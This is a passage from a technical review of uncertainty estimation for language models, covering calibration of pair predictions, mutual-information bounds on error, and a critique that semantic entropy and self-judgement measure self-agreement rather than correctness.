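The reply is that a calibrated estimate promises only the average error over inputs that the model treats alike, and that calibration limits how common the counterexamples can be. Suppose a model gives each of three answers a probability of 1/3, but after seeing one, expects the next answer to match it with probability 0.9. If its pair predictions are calibrated, two independent answers to a question in this group really do match 90% of the time on average. When all three answers are equally likely, they match only 1/3 of the time, and they can't match more than 100% of the time on any other question. If f is the share of questions in the group with three equally likely answers, then

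0.9 ≤ f/3 + (1 − f)

so f is at most 0.15. If the model expects a match every time, as when each member of the ensemble is certain of its answer, f must be zero.

High mutual information implies high error only if the pair predictions are calibrated, and then only on average over a group. Within a group, two answers are independent once the input is fixed, so the earlier upper limit applies with the input in place of the unknown θ. The mutual information between the answers therefore can't exceed the information that the input gives about one answer, which is the average of KL(q‖p) over the group. In the example, the mutual information is 0.70 nats, so the average error is at least 0.70 nats.

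Nobody has established that calibration for a model that has only been prompted, and the results on MAQA\* are evidence against it. If a model's reported ignorance matched its average error in each group, sorting questions by reported ignorance would roughly sort them by error, and the scores should be well above 0.5 unless the reports hardly varied. The Wikipedia counts may be partly responsible for the low scores. Tomov and colleagues conclude that models need training that accounts for uncertainty, and they mention training on joint predictions as a recent approach, but they did not test a model trained that way.

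### Self-agreement and truth

Chen, Da and colleagues (2026) make a broader criticism in another paper titled *Position*. They argue that the mainstream methods for language models are a form of *clustering*, which groups items by similarity without information about what the groups should be. Semantic entropy, for example, can show that a model's answers are consistent, but not that they are correct.

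Chen and colleagues found little agreement between the methods when they compared the 10% of questions that each one rated most uncertain, using Qwen2.5-32B on a science quiz. The overlap between semantic entropy and self-judgement was 0.080, measured as the number of questions on both lists divided by the number on at least one. The two lists therefore shared about 15% of their questions, compared with the 10% expected by chance. Either at least one of the two methods is a poor guide to which answers are wrong, or they detect different kinds of error.

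Their case is weaker for self-judgement, which does not compare answers with each other. They call it implicit clustering because the model's internal states form separate groups for answers it rates as likely and unlikely to be true. But the model computes its rating from those same states, so we should expect some separation with any score computed this way.

They also consider the reply that uncertainty is supposed to describe a model's beliefs, not the facts. They accept the distinction but think a measure is useless as a safeguard if it reports high confidence in a false answer. Both positions are reasonable because they concern different uses. People need to know whether an answer is correct when deciding whether to act on it, but they may want to know what the model would learn from when choosing what data to collect.

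Chen and colleagues do not discuss conditional predictions, and their description only partly fits them. The two coin models agree with themselves equally often when each toss is sampled separately, but their conditional predictions differ. Showing a model an answer can therefore give us information that we could not get by grouping separate samples. But if a method only prompts the model, all of that information still comes from the model. Repeated prompts, mutual information and long runs of generated answers can all miss a false belief that the model holds firmly, so the main criticism applies to them.

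It applies much less to pair training, which uses answers from outside the model. Chen and colleagues exempt methods that learn from labelled data, and pair training is close to these, although its labels are other people's answers rather than judgments of true or false. Pair training measures agreement with the source of those answers, so it still can't detect a mistake that the experts share.

Repeated answers also weaken their claim that uncertainty has no ground truth because nobody can observe how uncertain a model ought to be. The claim is correct when only one answer is collected. But when many people label the same image, as in CIFAR-10H, the spread of their labels directly estimates the aleatoric part of the uncertainty, and a tester can compare the model's prediction with it.

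Their most practical proposal is to judge a method by its worst failures, because an average score can be high when most questions are easy. They would allow false alarms on only a very small share of correct answers, such as 0.1%, and count how many errors the method still catches. None of the tests of conditional predictions described here includes this measurement. The existing datasets are also too small for it, since 0.1% of the 468 questions in MAQA\* is less than one question.

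Prompted estimates could gain some of the same outside support without retraining the model. Johnson and colleagues' correction with held-out pairs works with variance estimates from any source, as long as each question has two possible outcomes, such as "this answer" and "any other". A tester could collect two independent answers to each of several thousand questions, compute the epistemic variance from repeated prompts, and measure how far it is from the real squared error. This would show whether a model's response to a shown answer reflects what it doesn't know and, if not, how much to rescale the estimate.
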